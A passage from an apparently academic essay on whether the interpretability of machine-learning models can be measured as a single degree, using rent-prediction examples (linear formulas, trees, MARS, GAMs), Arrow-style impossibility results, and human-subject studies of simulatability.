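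The rent tree is not continuous. For a ten-year-old building three kilometers out, the predicted rent jumps from 900 to 1,400 when the area exceeds 60 square meters. Because of this jump, the tree isn't smooth or linear either. It happens to be monotone, since more area never lowers the rent and more distance or age never raises it. But suppose we add a leaf that predicts 1,300 for large apartments in buildings more than 80 years old. The rent for a large apartment now falls from 1,400 to 1,150 as the building ages, then rises to 1,300. The tree is barely harder to understand, but it is no longer monotone.

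None of the four properties is sufficient for interpretability either, because a linear formula with ten thousand inputs has all of them.

Constant functions, such as "the rent is 1,000 for every apartment", are the only functions that both trees and linear models can represent. This one is a tree with no splits and also a linear model whose weights are all zero. If a tree has a split with different values on each side, its function has a jump, which no linear function has. Räz calls constant functions maximally interpretable, but a definition of interpretability that covered only them would be useless.

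This result depends on his restriction to continuous inputs. If the only input is whether the apartment has a balcony, a tree that predicts 850 without one and 900 with one computes the same function as the formula 850 + 50 × balcony. Allowing such inputs increases the overlap, but the rent tree still has no equivalent formula of this kind, because it jumps at 60 square meters.

Another candidate is a short description, since both rent models fit on an index card, but a short description helps only if people can see what follows from it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, compare interpretability to description length. But a program that generates seemingly random numbers can also be short, and nobody can anticipate its output by reading it. Gambhir and colleagues use such generators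 as an example of something that people can predict in principle but not in practice.

### MARS

The two remaining families show what happens to interpretability as models become more flexible. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) is a method that combines features of linear models and trees. It is built from hinge functions, written (x − t)₊, which equal x − t when x is above a point t, called a knot, and 0 otherwise. For example, (area − 60)₊ is 0 for a 50-square-meter apartment and 20 for an 80-square-meter one.

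A MARS model is a weighted sum of hinges and products of hinges:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁h₁(x) + β₂h₂(x) + …

The algorithm starts with a constant. At each step it adds a mirror-image pair of hinges, (x − t)₊ and (t − x)₊, each multiplied by a term that is already in the model. It chooses the pair that reduces the error most. Once it has built a model that is too large, it removes terms one at a time. For rents, the result might be

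rent = 500 + 12·(area − 30)₊ − 25·(distance − 2)₊ − 0.5·(area − 60)₊·(distance − 5)₊ − 4·(area − 90)₊

For an apartment of 80 square meters, eight kilometers out, this gives 500 + 600 − 150 − 30 − 0 = 920.

In this order the terms are hard to take in. The remedy is the ANOVA decomposition, named after the statistical method "analysis of variance", which collects the terms that involve the same variables:

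f(x) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

The first sum contains the effects of single variables, the next contains interactions between two variables, and so on. Friedman (1991) explains in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines* that this form separates additive contributions from interactions.

In the example, one function combines the two hinges that involve only area. Apart from the interaction between area and distance, each square meter adds 12 to the rent between 30 and 90 square meters and 8 above 90, and each kilometer beyond the second lowers the rent by 25. The interaction applies only to apartments larger than 60 square meters and more than five kilometers out. For an 80-square-meter apartment, each kilometer beyond the fifth lowers the rent by 35 instead of 25. Age isn't in the model, so the landlord can ignore it.

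The landlord can also plot the parts, as a curve for each variable and a surface for each pair. An interaction among three variables is much harder to picture, so limiting interactions to pairs makes a MARS model considerably more interpretable, and excluding them altogether makes it more interpretable still.

### Two kinds of simplicity

MARS also has to decide how many terms to keep. It does so by a criterion called generalized cross-validation (GCV), which increases a model's measured error according to its complexity:

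GCV = average squared error / (1 − (r + cK)/N)²

Here N is the number of examples, r is the number of terms, K is the number of knots and c is the penalty for each knot. The chosen model is the one with the lowest GCV.

Räz points out that simplicity here is a sum of two things. A low r is the kind of simplicity people look for in linear models, and a low K is the kind they look for in trees, because a knot divides a variable's range much as a split does. The parameter c sets how much r and K count relative to each other.

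Suppose model A has 13 terms and 6 knots, model B has 10 terms and 7 knots, and both have the same average error on the same rentals. If each knot adds 2 to a model's complexity, A's complexity is 13 + 12 = 25 and B's is 10 + 14 = 24, so MARS selects B. If each knot adds 3, the models tie, and if each adds 4, the totals are 37 and 38, so MARS selects A.

According to Räz, no theory justifies one exchange rate over another, so the choice is pragmatic and people can base it on accuracy. A mathematical argument supports a rate of 2 for models without interactions, but it concerns prediction error. In simulations of more general models, the best rate was usually between 2 and 4, and accuracy hardly varied within that range. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer A or B.

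GCV is limited as evidence about interpretability, though, because it is designed to estimate how well a model will predict new cases. It penalizes extra knots because they make it easier to fit noise. Even if a theory set the penalty at exactly 3, we wouldn't know whether people find a knot three times as hard to understand as a term. The example does show that "choose the simpler model" is an incomplete instruction when there are two things to count.

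### GAMs

Generalized additive models, or GAMs, extend linear models in another direction. They replace each weight with a curve:

f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curves can have almost any smooth shape, but each depends on a single input. A GAM for rents might be

rent = 250 + 100·√area − 20·distance − 4·age + 0.04·age²

For an apartment of 49 square meters, four kilometers out, in a 20-year-old building, this gives 250 + 700 − 80 − 80 + 16 = 806.

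The curves in a real GAM usually have no short formula. A procedure called backfitting starts with a rough guess for every curve, adjusts one to the data while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next, and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing. People then look at a plot of each curve.

In the example, the curve for age falls until 50 years and then rises. Going from a 20-year-old building to a 100-year-old one adds 64 to the rent, whatever the apartment's area or distance. The landlord can therefore study age separately, just as with the linear formula. But one more year now lowers the rent by about 2 in a 20-year-old building and raises it by about 4 in a 100-year-old one, so the landlord can no longer infer the whole function from its behavior around one apartment.

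People understand both MARS models and GAMs by using the form of the function to break it into parts, then plotting the parts or reasoning about them one at a time. The models differ in which parts are hard to understand. A GAM excludes interactions, but its curves can be complicated, while MARS allows interactions but builds them from simple pieces. MARS also drops inputs that contribute little, whereas an automatically fitted GAM has a curve for every input.

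### Four dimensions

Räz draws four dimensions from these cases: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the nonlinearity in single variables, and the order and complexity of interactions. The order of an interaction is the number of variables it involves. The table compares the four rent models with a typical large network for classifying photos.

| Model | Inputs used | Size | Nonlinearity in single variables | Interactions |
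|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent formula | 3 | 4 parameters | none | none |
| Rent tree | 3 | 4 leaves | steps | pairs, through yes-or-no checks |
| MARS example | 2 | 5 terms | bends | one pair, through a product |
| GAM example | 3 | 3 curves and a constant | smooth curves | none |
| Photo network | over 100,000 | millions of parameters | strong | high-order |

Interpretability generally falls as the number of inputs grows. Lipton raised this as a problem for linear models, because people can lose their overview of a formula with very many inputs even if they understand how linear models work. Räz accepts the point but replies that it applies to every family of models. Only the inputs that a model uses reduce its interpretability. A database might hold 300 facts about each apartment, but if the tree uses only area, distance and age, the landlord can ignore the other 297. Inputs with zero weight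 in a linear model can be ignored too, and statisticians use techniques that set most weights to zero partly to make models easier to interpret.

Larger models are also harder to understand. A linear model has one weight per input, so its size grows with the number of inputs. A decision tree's size can vary even when the number of inputs is fixed, since a tree that uses three inputs can have four leaves or four thousand.

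Models differ in how nonlinear the effect of a single variable can be. A GAM fits smooth curves, while MARS fits straight lines with bends. The landlord can describe a line with two bends in a sentence, but a smooth curve may rise and fall many times and so take longer to describe.

Interactions make a model harder to understand because the landlord can't study the variables one by one. The essay *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* calls interaction the main cause of uninterpretability in models that add up the predictions of many trees. A typical one has about a hundred trees, each with up to three levels of checks, and nobody can keep all that in mind. But if every tree had just one check, we could add up all the trees that check area and draw the result as a single graph, then do the same for distance and age. This would work for any number of trees, so how much size matters seems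 to depend on whether there are interactions.

The list may not be complete. In the 2022 version of the paper, Räz wrote of "at least four dimensions" and added that they need not characterize the degree of interpretability completely or uniquely. One plausible addition is how meaningful the inputs are. The earlier rent formula, for example, has only one input, the square of the distance divided by the logarithm of the building's age. If we go by that input, the formula does about as well as possible on all four dimensions, but the landlord would struggle to say what it predicts for older buildings.

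The landlord's difficulty is in knowing what the model predicts for a given apartment, which is exactly what functional interpretability is about. Räz might set this problem aside as one about how the model relates to the world, as he does with Lipton's complaint about heavily engineered inputs, but that seems too quick here. A better reply would be to count distance and age as the real inputs. The formula then has a strong nonlinearity and an interaction, so the difficulty does show up on the four dimensions. But someone then has to decide which inputs to count before measuring anything.

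Räz places deep neural networks at the low end of all four dimensions. They usually take inputs such as images, which contain a great many numbers. They also have a huge number of parameters, are highly nonlinear and capture high-order interactions. This is true of typical networks but not all of them. The small rent network discussed earlier does well on inputs and size, with three inputs and 21 parameters, but its nonlinearity and interactions make it less interpretable.

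### How small is a small tree?

Räz's argument that interpretability is a matter of degree also depends on model size. A tree that can grow without limit can reproduce any finite set of data exactly. With 10,000 past rentals, the algorithm can keep splitting until every rental has its own leaf, and reading the tree is then about as informative as reading a list of 10,000 rentals. The linear rent formula can't reproduce every data set exactly, because it has only four numbers to adjust.

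People who call decision trees interpretable must mean small ones. If they treat interpretability as a yes-or-no property rather than a matter of degree, they have to specify how small.

But this doesn't rule out a good cutoff. Räz himself accepts that people may be unable to grasp a given kind of model once it has more than a certain number of inputs. Interpretability can decrease gradually and still reach a point where people can no longer grasp the model at all, just as a room can get gradually darker until nobody in it can read.

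Adding leaves to a decision tree does not always make it less interpretable. A tree with 4,000 leaves that adds 1.20 to the rent for each tenth of a square meter is easier to understand than many irregular trees with 400. So the claim should be only that a larger tree is less interpretable than a smaller one that is otherwise similar. That is still a good reason to use degrees when comparing trees, but a hospital that has to accept or reject a particular tree needs a cutoff.

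### Access, openness and documentation

Räz's dimensions all describe the function or how people represent it. Gambhir and colleagues, who write for physicists, argue that fully understanding a model's structure also depends on access (whether people can query the model), openness (whether its makers have released the parameters and code), documentation (whether the model and its training are described) and reproducibility (whether someone could train it again). They call these axes "orthogonal to mechanistic interpretability", meaning that they don't depend on how simple the model's mechanism is. They write that an inaccessible model cannot be interpreted no matter how simple it is.

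Their ranking of models reflects this. Proprietary models, whose users can't see the function or how its makers produced it, rank lowest. Deep networks with public code rank above them, followed by simpler machine-learning models such as collections of decision trees. Classical laws, such as Newton's law of gravity, and fits with few parameters rank highest. They warn that the ranking is subjective, because interpretability depends on what a user can interpret.

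Suppose a company buys the landlord's rent formula and keeps it secret on its own server. On the wider notion, the formula drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, although its contents haven't changed. The definition of interpretability as the extent to which people *can* understand a model is compatible with either ranking, because people can't understand the formula while it's secret, but could in a minute if the company showed it to them.

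In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) distinguishes what we want to explain from what we use to explain it. For example, we might explain a model's behavior using its parameters and training procedure, or using only its answers to new inputs. Access and openness determine what we can use, without changing what we want to explain.

How much access people need depends on the model. If the company answers queries and says the formula is linear, the landlord can work it out from four predictions. If the model is a tree, the landlord needs many more and may still miss a small group of apartments. Reproducibility matters for understanding why training produced these weights, but the landlord can know everything the formula does without being able to retrain it.

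Some other distinctions concern what people want to understand rather than how well they understand it. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish mechanistic interpretation, which explains a model's internal operations, from functional interpretation, which explains its whole mapping from input to output. They also distinguish local interpretation, which concerns a single data point, from global interpretation. A model could be easy to interpret in one of these ways and hard in another, so anyone who assigns it a degree of interpretability has to specify which kind they are measuring.

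Access also differs from the four dimensions. A model with more inputs can compensate by having fewer interactions, but nothing else about a model can compensate for a complete lack of access. In that respect access is more like a necessary condition than a dimension. Lack of access also needs a different remedy, since a contract can give the hospital access to a secret formula but can't make a tree with four thousand irregular leaves easier to understand. It therefore seems better to leave access and openness out of the degree D(M) and let the hospital require them separately.

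## Can the respects be combined into a single degree?

A threshold definition needs a single number D(M) for every model, but Räz found at least four dimensions on which models can differ. If one model does better than another on all of them, we can call it more interpretable without weighing the dimensions against each other, but in most pairs neither model does better on all of them.

### One dimension alone

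We could avoid weighing the dimensions against each other by using only one. Räz considers interaction order, which is appealing because interactions among more than two variables are hard to picture.

His counterexample is small trees. Suppose a tree predicts a rent of 1,500 for apartments larger than 60 square meters, at most five kilometers out and at most 30 years old, and 900 for all others. The effect of each variable depends on both of the others, so the interaction order is three. A GAM with 300 inputs, each with its own irregular curve, has order one. By order alone, the GAM is more interpretable, although a landlord could memorize the tree in a minute and would need an afternoon to look through the GAM's plots.

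Räz explains that the interactions in a tree are very simple, a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. Other single dimensions are no better as measures of interpretability. The number of inputs alone would make the small rent network, which has three, more interpretable than a linear formula with four.

### Three models and no winner

The table compares three MARS models, which represent the effect of each input with line segments joined at knots. Lower numbers are better in every column.

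| Model | Inputs | Knots per input | Interaction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Y | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 16 | 2 | 1 |

X has few inputs but is highly nonlinear, Y is nearly linear but has three interacting variables, and Z has no interactions but many inputs.

We might call one model more interpretable than another if it does better on most dimensions. By this rule, X is more interpretable than Y because it has fewer inputs and a lower order, and Y is more interpretable than Z because it has fewer inputs and fewer knots. But Z is more interpretable than X because it has fewer knots and a lower order. No single degree D can match these comparisons, because D(X) would have to be greater than D(Y), D(Y) greater than D(Z), and D(Z) greater than D(X).

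The Marquis de Condorcet discovered the same pattern in voting in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts. Three voters can each rank three candidates consistently while majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For interpretability, the dimensions take the place of the voters.

A weighted cost avoids the circle:

cost = inputs + a × knots + b × order

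The weight a is the number of extra inputs that we consider as bad as one extra knot per input, and b is the number that we consider as bad as raising the interaction order by one.

| Weights | X | Y | Z | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 11 | 12 | 19 | X |
| a = 5, b = 1 | 31 | 16 | 27 | Y |
| a = 1, b = 10 | 29 | 39 | 28 | Z |

Each row gives a consistent ranking, but every model comes first in one row. Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on what we count. If we count the knots in the whole model (20, 8 and 32) instead of the knots per input, the totals with equal weights are 26, 19 and 49, and Y comes first instead of X.

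Anyone who publishes a combined score has to choose such weights. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (Margot and Luta, 2020) scores algorithms that produce rules by a weighted sum of predictive accuracy, stability and simplicity, and the analyst chooses the weights to suit the purpose. *SR4-Fit* (2026) extends the score to four components (accuracy, stability, the number of rules and the complexity of each rule) and gives each a weight of 0.25.

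With these weights, raising the accuracy component by 0.2 adds 0.05 to the score, even if the rules are no easier to understand. Margot and Luta include accuracy because it gives people confidence that the model is truthful. That matters for understanding *with* a model, but accuracy should arguably have zero weight in a measure of understanding *of* a model.

### Arrow's conditions

A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 leaves little room for a rule that avoids both the circle and the arbitrary weights. The theorem is about combining individual people's preferences into a ranking for a whole society, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2024), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply it to words such as "healthy". If one person has a strong heart and weak bones and another has the reverse, which of them is healthier depends on how we combine the two dimensions.

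For "interpretable", the theorem concerns rules that take every model's standing on every dimension and return an overall ranking. There are six conditions:

- Order only: the rule uses just the order of the models on each dimension. It ignores the size of the gaps and can't weigh a gap on one dimension against a gap on another.
- A full ranking: for any two models, the rule puts one above the other or declares a tie (completeness). If M is at least as interpretable as N, and N is at least as interpretable as P, then M is at least as interpretable as P (transitivity).
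- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer whatever standings the models have.
- Weak Pareto: if M does better than N on every dimension, M is more interpretable overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of M and N depends only on the standings of those two models.
- No dictator: there is no dimension that settles the order of two models whenever they differ on it.

No rule meets all six conditions if there are at least three models and a finite number of dimensions. The only condition that majority counting does not meet is the full ranking, while the weighted cost meets all but the "order only" condition.

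If all six conditions governed the word "interpretable", the word would be incoherent, because we could call one model more interpretable than another in some respect but never overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find such incoherence implausible for most adjectives, because people seem to use them without trouble and without having a single dimension in mind. This argument is weaker for "interpretable" than for "healthy", since Lipton and Krishnan doubt that researchers mean one clear thing by the word. Still, hardly anyone would hesitate to call the rent formula more interpretable than a large photo network, so it makes sense to ask which condition fails.

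### Four conditions that are hard to drop

D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider Weak Pareto almost indisputable. If we allowed a dictator, a single dimension would again decide the ranking, the others would only break ties, and the small tree would still rank below the GAM with 300 curves.

Without independence, adding a model can change how two others compare. In the voting method known as Borda counting, each model gets points for its place on each dimension. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, X, Y and Z all get six points. If we add a model W with five inputs, six knots per input and order four, and first place now earns four points, X gets nine points and Y and Z get eight each. W is worse than X in every respect, so nobody would choose it, but adding it makes X more interpretable than Y by this count.

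Margot and Luta's score has a similar limitation. They warn that it depends on which algorithms are compared and is meaningful only within that set. This doesn't matter when someone wants the best of five candidates, but it makes the score unsuitable for a threshold definition, under which a hospital's model could stop being interpretable because a competitor released a simpler one.

Dropping unrestricted domain looks more promising. One might argue that the rule needn't cover a case where X has 16 inputs, because a model with 16 inputs would be a different model, so X couldn't have had them. Philosophers have made similar objections about moral values and scientific theories. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, reply that impossibility results return even if we hold everything's standings fixed, provided the things we compare are varied enough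 and the rule treats the same pattern of standings the same way wherever it occurs.

Models are certainly varied. Programmers can build a MARS model with almost any combination of inputs, knots and interaction order. A few combinations can't be built, since three variables can't interact in a model that uses only two, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that weaker versions of the domain condition also lead to impossibility.

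### Giving up the full ranking

D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the best ways out are to relax one of the two remaining conditions. One option is to give up completeness and call a model at least as interpretable as another only if it does at least as well on every dimension. The rent formula is then still more interpretable than the photo network, but no two of X, Y and Z can be ranked against each other.

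Some machine-learning researchers measure different respects of interpretability separately. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures the share of available inputs that a model uses, the share of pairs of inputs that interact, and the share of inputs whose effect changes direction. All three measures depend only on the predictor function, so they apply to any family of models.

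*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a similar approach by Molnar and colleagues. They count the inputs a model uses and the straight segments needed to approximate each input's average effect, and they measure interaction as the share of variation that the inputs' individual effects don't explain. They then search for models that do well on these three measures and on prediction error. Such a search can discard any model that another one beats on every measure and leave people to choose among the rest, which would include X, Y and Z.

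As an account of "more interpretable", though, this leaves too many pairs of models unranked. A linear formula with 17 inputs is surely more interpretable than a MARS model with 16 inputs, 50 knots per input and interactions among eight variables. But the formula has one more input, so it isn't better on every dimension.

The other way to give up the full ranking is to drop transitivity and accept the circle. A few philosophers accept circles for "better than", though most reject them. If a hospital accepted the circle, its choice would depend on the order of its comparisons. If it compares X with Y and then the winner with Z, it ends up with Z. Starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with X and Z leads to Y.

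Mathematicians have shown that majority counting and the every-dimension rule are each the only rule that meets certain further conditions. Either result could give a principled reason to choose its rule, but both assume that the rule treats all dimensions alike. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that this assumption makes sense for voters, who deserve equal treatment, but that fairness doesn't require treating dimensions equally. Interaction order, for example, may matter more than the number of knots.

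### Exchange rates

The remaining way to avoid the impossibility is to drop the order-only condition and allow comparisons across dimensions. Knowing the size of the gap within each dimension is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the economist Amartya Sen's finding that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't remove the impossibility unless we can also compare strengths between people. Similarly, Y has four more inputs than X and four fewer knots per input, but we can't say which is more interpretable until we know how many inputs a knot is worth.

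Grades avoid this problem only if each grade means the same on every dimension. Suppose we grade models "good", "acceptable" or "poor" on each dimension and rank them by their middle grade. If the best of the three models on each dimension gets "good", the next "acceptable" and the last "poor", each model gets one of each grade, so they tie and there is no circle. But calling both eight inputs and two knots "acceptable" already requires a decision about how to weigh inputs against knots.

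We could also multiply instead of adding. D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe a family of rules that raise an object's value on each dimension to a chosen power and then multiply the results. These rules suit quantities with a natural zero, such as length, and require only that we can compare values on each dimension in percentage terms. In our example, inputs × knots × order gives 40 for X, 24 for Y and 32 for Z, so Y comes first with the lowest product. The powers act as weights, so changing them can change the ranking. X comes first if we square the number of inputs, and Z does if we square the interaction order.

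Multiplication also has a problem with zero. A linear formula with ten thousand inputs has no knots, so its product is zero and it ranks ahead of every model with knots. We can fix this by counting the straight segments of each curve, which always number one more than the knots. But then the products are 4 × 6 × 2, 8 × 2 × 3 and 16 × 3 × 1, which all equal 48, so Y's lead depended entirely on counting knots rather than segments. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, since adding one to every model's knot count leaves the order unchanged.

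Neither theory nor prediction error settled how to weight terms against knots in MARS. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) instead takes its weights from people's survey answers, which raises the separate question of whether a degree of interpretability can be based on human performance.

### Dimensions on different scales

Some dimensions are not counts. If we include how meaningful the inputs are, we may be able to say that floor area is clearer than the logarithm of a distance, but not that it is twice as clear. This is an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, we can also compare the gaps between values, and on a ratio scale, such as length, we can also say that one thing has twice as much as another.

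Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. Suppose the dimensions fall into two or more groups, each with one of the usual kinds of scale, and we can't compare dimensions from different groups. Suppose we also want a full ranking that meets conditions much like Arrow's and is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in standings never overturn a clear verdict. Khmelnitskaya proved that any such ranking must depend on one group alone. In our case, the ranking would either ignore the meaningfulness of the inputs or depend on nothing else.

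We could avoid this problem by dropping continuity. For example, we could rank models by meaningfulness first and use the counts only to break ties. But then the slightest gain in meaningfulness would outweigh a thousand extra inputs.

Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject the assumption that a change of scale must never affect the ranking. Suppose a table lists the sizes of some models and all the figures double. This could be because someone switched from kilobytes to half-kilobytes, which shouldn't change which model is more interpretable, or because the models really are twice as large, which might. The usual mathematical framework contains only numbers without units, so it represents both cases the same way, and the ranking has to be the same in both.

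A real change may well affect the ranking. With a = 5 and b = 1, Y has a lower cost than X, 16 against 31. If both models used a hundred times as many inputs, Y's cost would be 808 and X's would be 427, and it seems reasonable for the number of inputs to determine the ranking in that case.

Without this assumption, many ways of combining the dimensions are available again. Hedden and Nebel don't argue for any of them, and they welcome the variety because different concepts may need different rules. But a threshold definition needs a particular rule, so their result removes an obstacle to defining D but doesn't define it.

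### What a count measures

These theorems may not apply to inputs and knots. Arrow's conditions let us use only the order on each dimension, but we also know that Z has exactly four times as many inputs as X. Counts, unlike lengths, have no arbitrary unit. Measurement theorists call scales of this kind absolute, and Hedden and Nebel explicitly set them aside.

But the number of inputs doesn't measure how much they reduce a model's interpretability. Going from 4 inputs to 8 may reduce it more than going from 104 to 108. Suppose that each doubling reduces interpretability by the same amount, so that 4, 8 and 16 inputs count as 2, 3 and 4 steps. With a = 1 and b = 1, the totals become 9 for X and 7 each for Y and Z. X came first when every input counted equally and now comes last, although the counts and the weights are the same.

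So if we know only that more inputs make a model harder to understand, we have only ordinal information about interpretability, even if we can count the inputs exactly. Arrow's theorem then applies. To avoid it, we need to know how the harm to interpretability increases along each dimension and how the dimensions compare.

How much each dimension counts may also differ between families of models. Interaction order seems to matter less in a small tree than in MARS, where the interactions are products of sloping lines. Similarly, D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that agility might count for less in how athletic a horse is than in how athletic a basketball player is. If the weights do differ between families, two models could score the same on every dimension and still differ in interpretability.

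Hedden and Nebel would take this as a sign that we haven't found the fundamental dimensions. That seems right for trees. The small tree is easy to interpret because its interactions are simple, and Räz's fourth dimension already includes the complexity of interactions as well as their order. But nobody has a measure of complexity that covers both yes-or-no checks and products of slopes.

Billa and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, conclude that they can't compare interpretability directly across classes of models. They compare linear models with one another by the number of nonzero coefficients, and trees by the number of nodes. *SR4-Fit* likewise computes its score only for models that consist of rules, so the rent formula has no score. These measures avoid the exchange rate, but each gives a degree for only one family of models, and D has to cover every family.

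### Vague or incomplete?

If several sets of weights are acceptable and nothing favors one over the others, X is more interpretable than Z on some of them and less on others. One interpretation is that neither model is at least as interpretable as the other, so the comparison is incomplete. The philosopher Hans Kamp's theory of adjectives has this consequence for words with several dimensions.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden think such comparisons are often vague instead. On their preferred view, it is definitely true that one of X and Z is at least as interpretable as the other, but it is indefinite which. Many people would say something similar about simple descriptions, for example that a tree with 40 leaves either is small or isn't, even though the meaning of "small" doesn't settle which.

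Their evidence is that these comparisons behave like other vague expressions. Take models like Z, with two knots per input and no interactions, and let the number of inputs grow from 4 to 1,000. The model with 4 inputs is clearly at least as interpretable as X, and the one with 1,000 clearly isn't, but no single added input seems to make the difference. This supports vagueness but doesn't rule out incompleteness. There could be a middle range where neither model is at least as interpretable as the other, and the edges of that range could be vague. D'Ambrosio and Hedden allow for this combination and officially take no side on completeness.

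If the comparison is incomplete, any single-number D misrepresents it, because any two numbers can be compared. If the comparison is only vague, each acceptable set of weights gives a good D, and the problem is that there is more than one such D.

Even if the weights are vague, rough evidence about them can settle many comparisons. X is more interpretable than Z exactly when 3a + b is less than 12. If we knew only that a and b both lie between 1 and 2, 3a + b would be at most 8, so X would definitely be more interpretable than Z. Y would definitely be more interpretable than Z too. Only the order of X and Y would remain open, because X is more interpretable at a = 1, b = 1 and Y is more interpretable at a = 2, b = 1.

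D'Ambrosio and Hedden extend their account to plain adjectives such as "healthy". On their view, something is healthy if it is at least as healthy as a standard set by the context. This has the same form as the threshold definition, and it can be vague in two ways, because both the standard and the weights may be unsettled. Suppose the hospital decides that a model is interpretable if it is at least as interpretable as Z. With the first set of weights in the cost table, X and Y both qualify. With the second, only Y does, and with the third, neither does. Fixing the threshold therefore doesn't settle which models are interpretable if D is still vague.

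### A limit on every dimension

Instead of using an overall degree, the hospital could set a maximum for each count, such as 10 inputs, 3 knots per input and interactions of order 2. A model would be interpretable if and only if it stayed within all three limits. Anyone can check this condition, and it requires no exchange rate between the counts.

The linguist Galit Sassoon proposes that some ordinary adjectives work this way. As D'Ambrosio and Hedden summarize her view, people are healthy if they reach the standard on every dimension of health, sick if they reach the standard for sickness on at least one, and intelligent if they reach the standard on enough dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object mainly to extending these rules to comparisons such as "healthier", so a hospital that only needs to accept or reject models can ignore that objection.

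The hospital does have to choose between the rules. Under the limits above, X fails on knots, Y on interaction order and Z on inputs. If the hospital treats "interpretable" like "healthy" and requires all three standards, it rejects X, Y and Z. If it treats the word like "intelligent" and requires any two of the standards, it accepts them all.

The main drawback of requiring a model to meet every standard is that strength on one dimension can't make up for weakness on another. The hospital rejects a linear formula with 11 inputs for having one too many, even though the formula would fit on an index card. Yet it accepts a MARS model with 10 inputs, three knots in each and interactions among all 45 pairs of inputs, because that model is within every limit. It also rejects the small tree with three checks, because the tree's interaction order is three. The hospital could set separate limits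 for trees, but it would have to justify each one.

The limits also give each model an overall degree, which is the lowest result of dividing each limit by the model's own count. X gets 10/4 = 2.5 for inputs, 3/5 = 0.6 for knots and 2/2 = 1 for order, so its degree is 0.6. Y gets about 0.67 and Z about 0.63. A model is within all the limits exactly when its degree is at least 1, which is a threshold definition, and the degrees put every pair of models in a definite order. But this method again requires an exchange rate, since 10 inputs now count as much as 3 knots. The degree also depends only on a model's worst dimension, so X would still get 0.6 if it used one input instead of four.

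## Can experiments on people supply the degree?

We could compare models by testing how well people use them, without deciding how many inputs a knot is worth. If landlords correctly predict 18 of 20 rents with model X and only 12 of 20 with model Y, then X is more interpretable to those landlords.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) argue for this approach in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They regard interpretability as a latent property, which nobody can change or measure directly. Designers can change things that influence it, such as the number of inputs, and researchers can measure things it influences, such as how well people predict a model's output. On this view, people's behavior has to define what is interpretable. That fits the definition of interpretability as the extent to which people can understand a model, but different measures of understanding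 don't always give the same result.

### What people can do when they understand

The most common test is simulatability, in which people predict a model's output. Lipton used the word to mean stepping through the whole calculation, but many experimenters accept a correct prediction however people reach it. Researchers also ask what-if questions, such as how the rent would change if the building were ten years older, and check whether people notice a model's mistakes. They often record how long people take and how confident they feel. For example, *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people predict the moves of a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The study measures their accuracy, response time and trust in the tree.

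Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, explain why performance on such tests might count as understanding. Philosophers, psychologists and education researchers tend to describe understanding in terms of what a person can do. Speith and colleagues sort these abilities into six clusters, roughly from least to most demanding.

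| Ability | Example with the rent formula | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | knowing that "840" is a monthly rent | most studies take it for granted |
| Assessing | noticing that a predicted rent is unreasonable | people choose the better of several models |
| Predicting | saying roughly what rent a new apartment will get | people predict outputs |
| Intervening | finding a change that brings the rent down to 800 | people pick an input to change |
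| Explaining | saying which inputs made a rent low, and how | people find the source of a model's failure |
| Designing | building such a formula from scratch | no known experiments |

A what-if question tests prediction if the experimenter names the change, and intervention if people have to find it themselves. The list leaves out speed because someone can be quick and wrong, though speed may show how much effort an ability takes. It also leaves out confidence, which is even weaker evidence, because psychologists have found that people systematically overestimate how well they understand everyday objects.

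Speith and colleagues want a concept that serves research on AI, and they compare their criteria to Carnap's. They don't offer the list as a definition of understanding or claim that the six abilities form a strict hierarchy. For example, someone who can explain how a hiring system ranked an applicant may not know enough about the job to judge whether the ranking was reasonable. Which ability matters also depends on the purpose. A rejected applicant needs to assess one decision, while an auditor also needs to predict whether future decisions will be fair. So the list gives several candidates for the degree D and no reason to prefer one for every purpose.

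### Trees, formulas and networks

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested two of these measures on 1,000 people. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear formula whose total is converted into a yes or no) and a small neural network. First they worked out the model's output for a given input, using a worksheet for the arithmetic in the regression and the network. Then one input value changed slightly, and they had to give the new output without a fresh worksheet. The correct answer was "yes" half the time, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time on either task.

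The results cover the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had really tried.

| Model | Ran it correctly | Answered the what-if question | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

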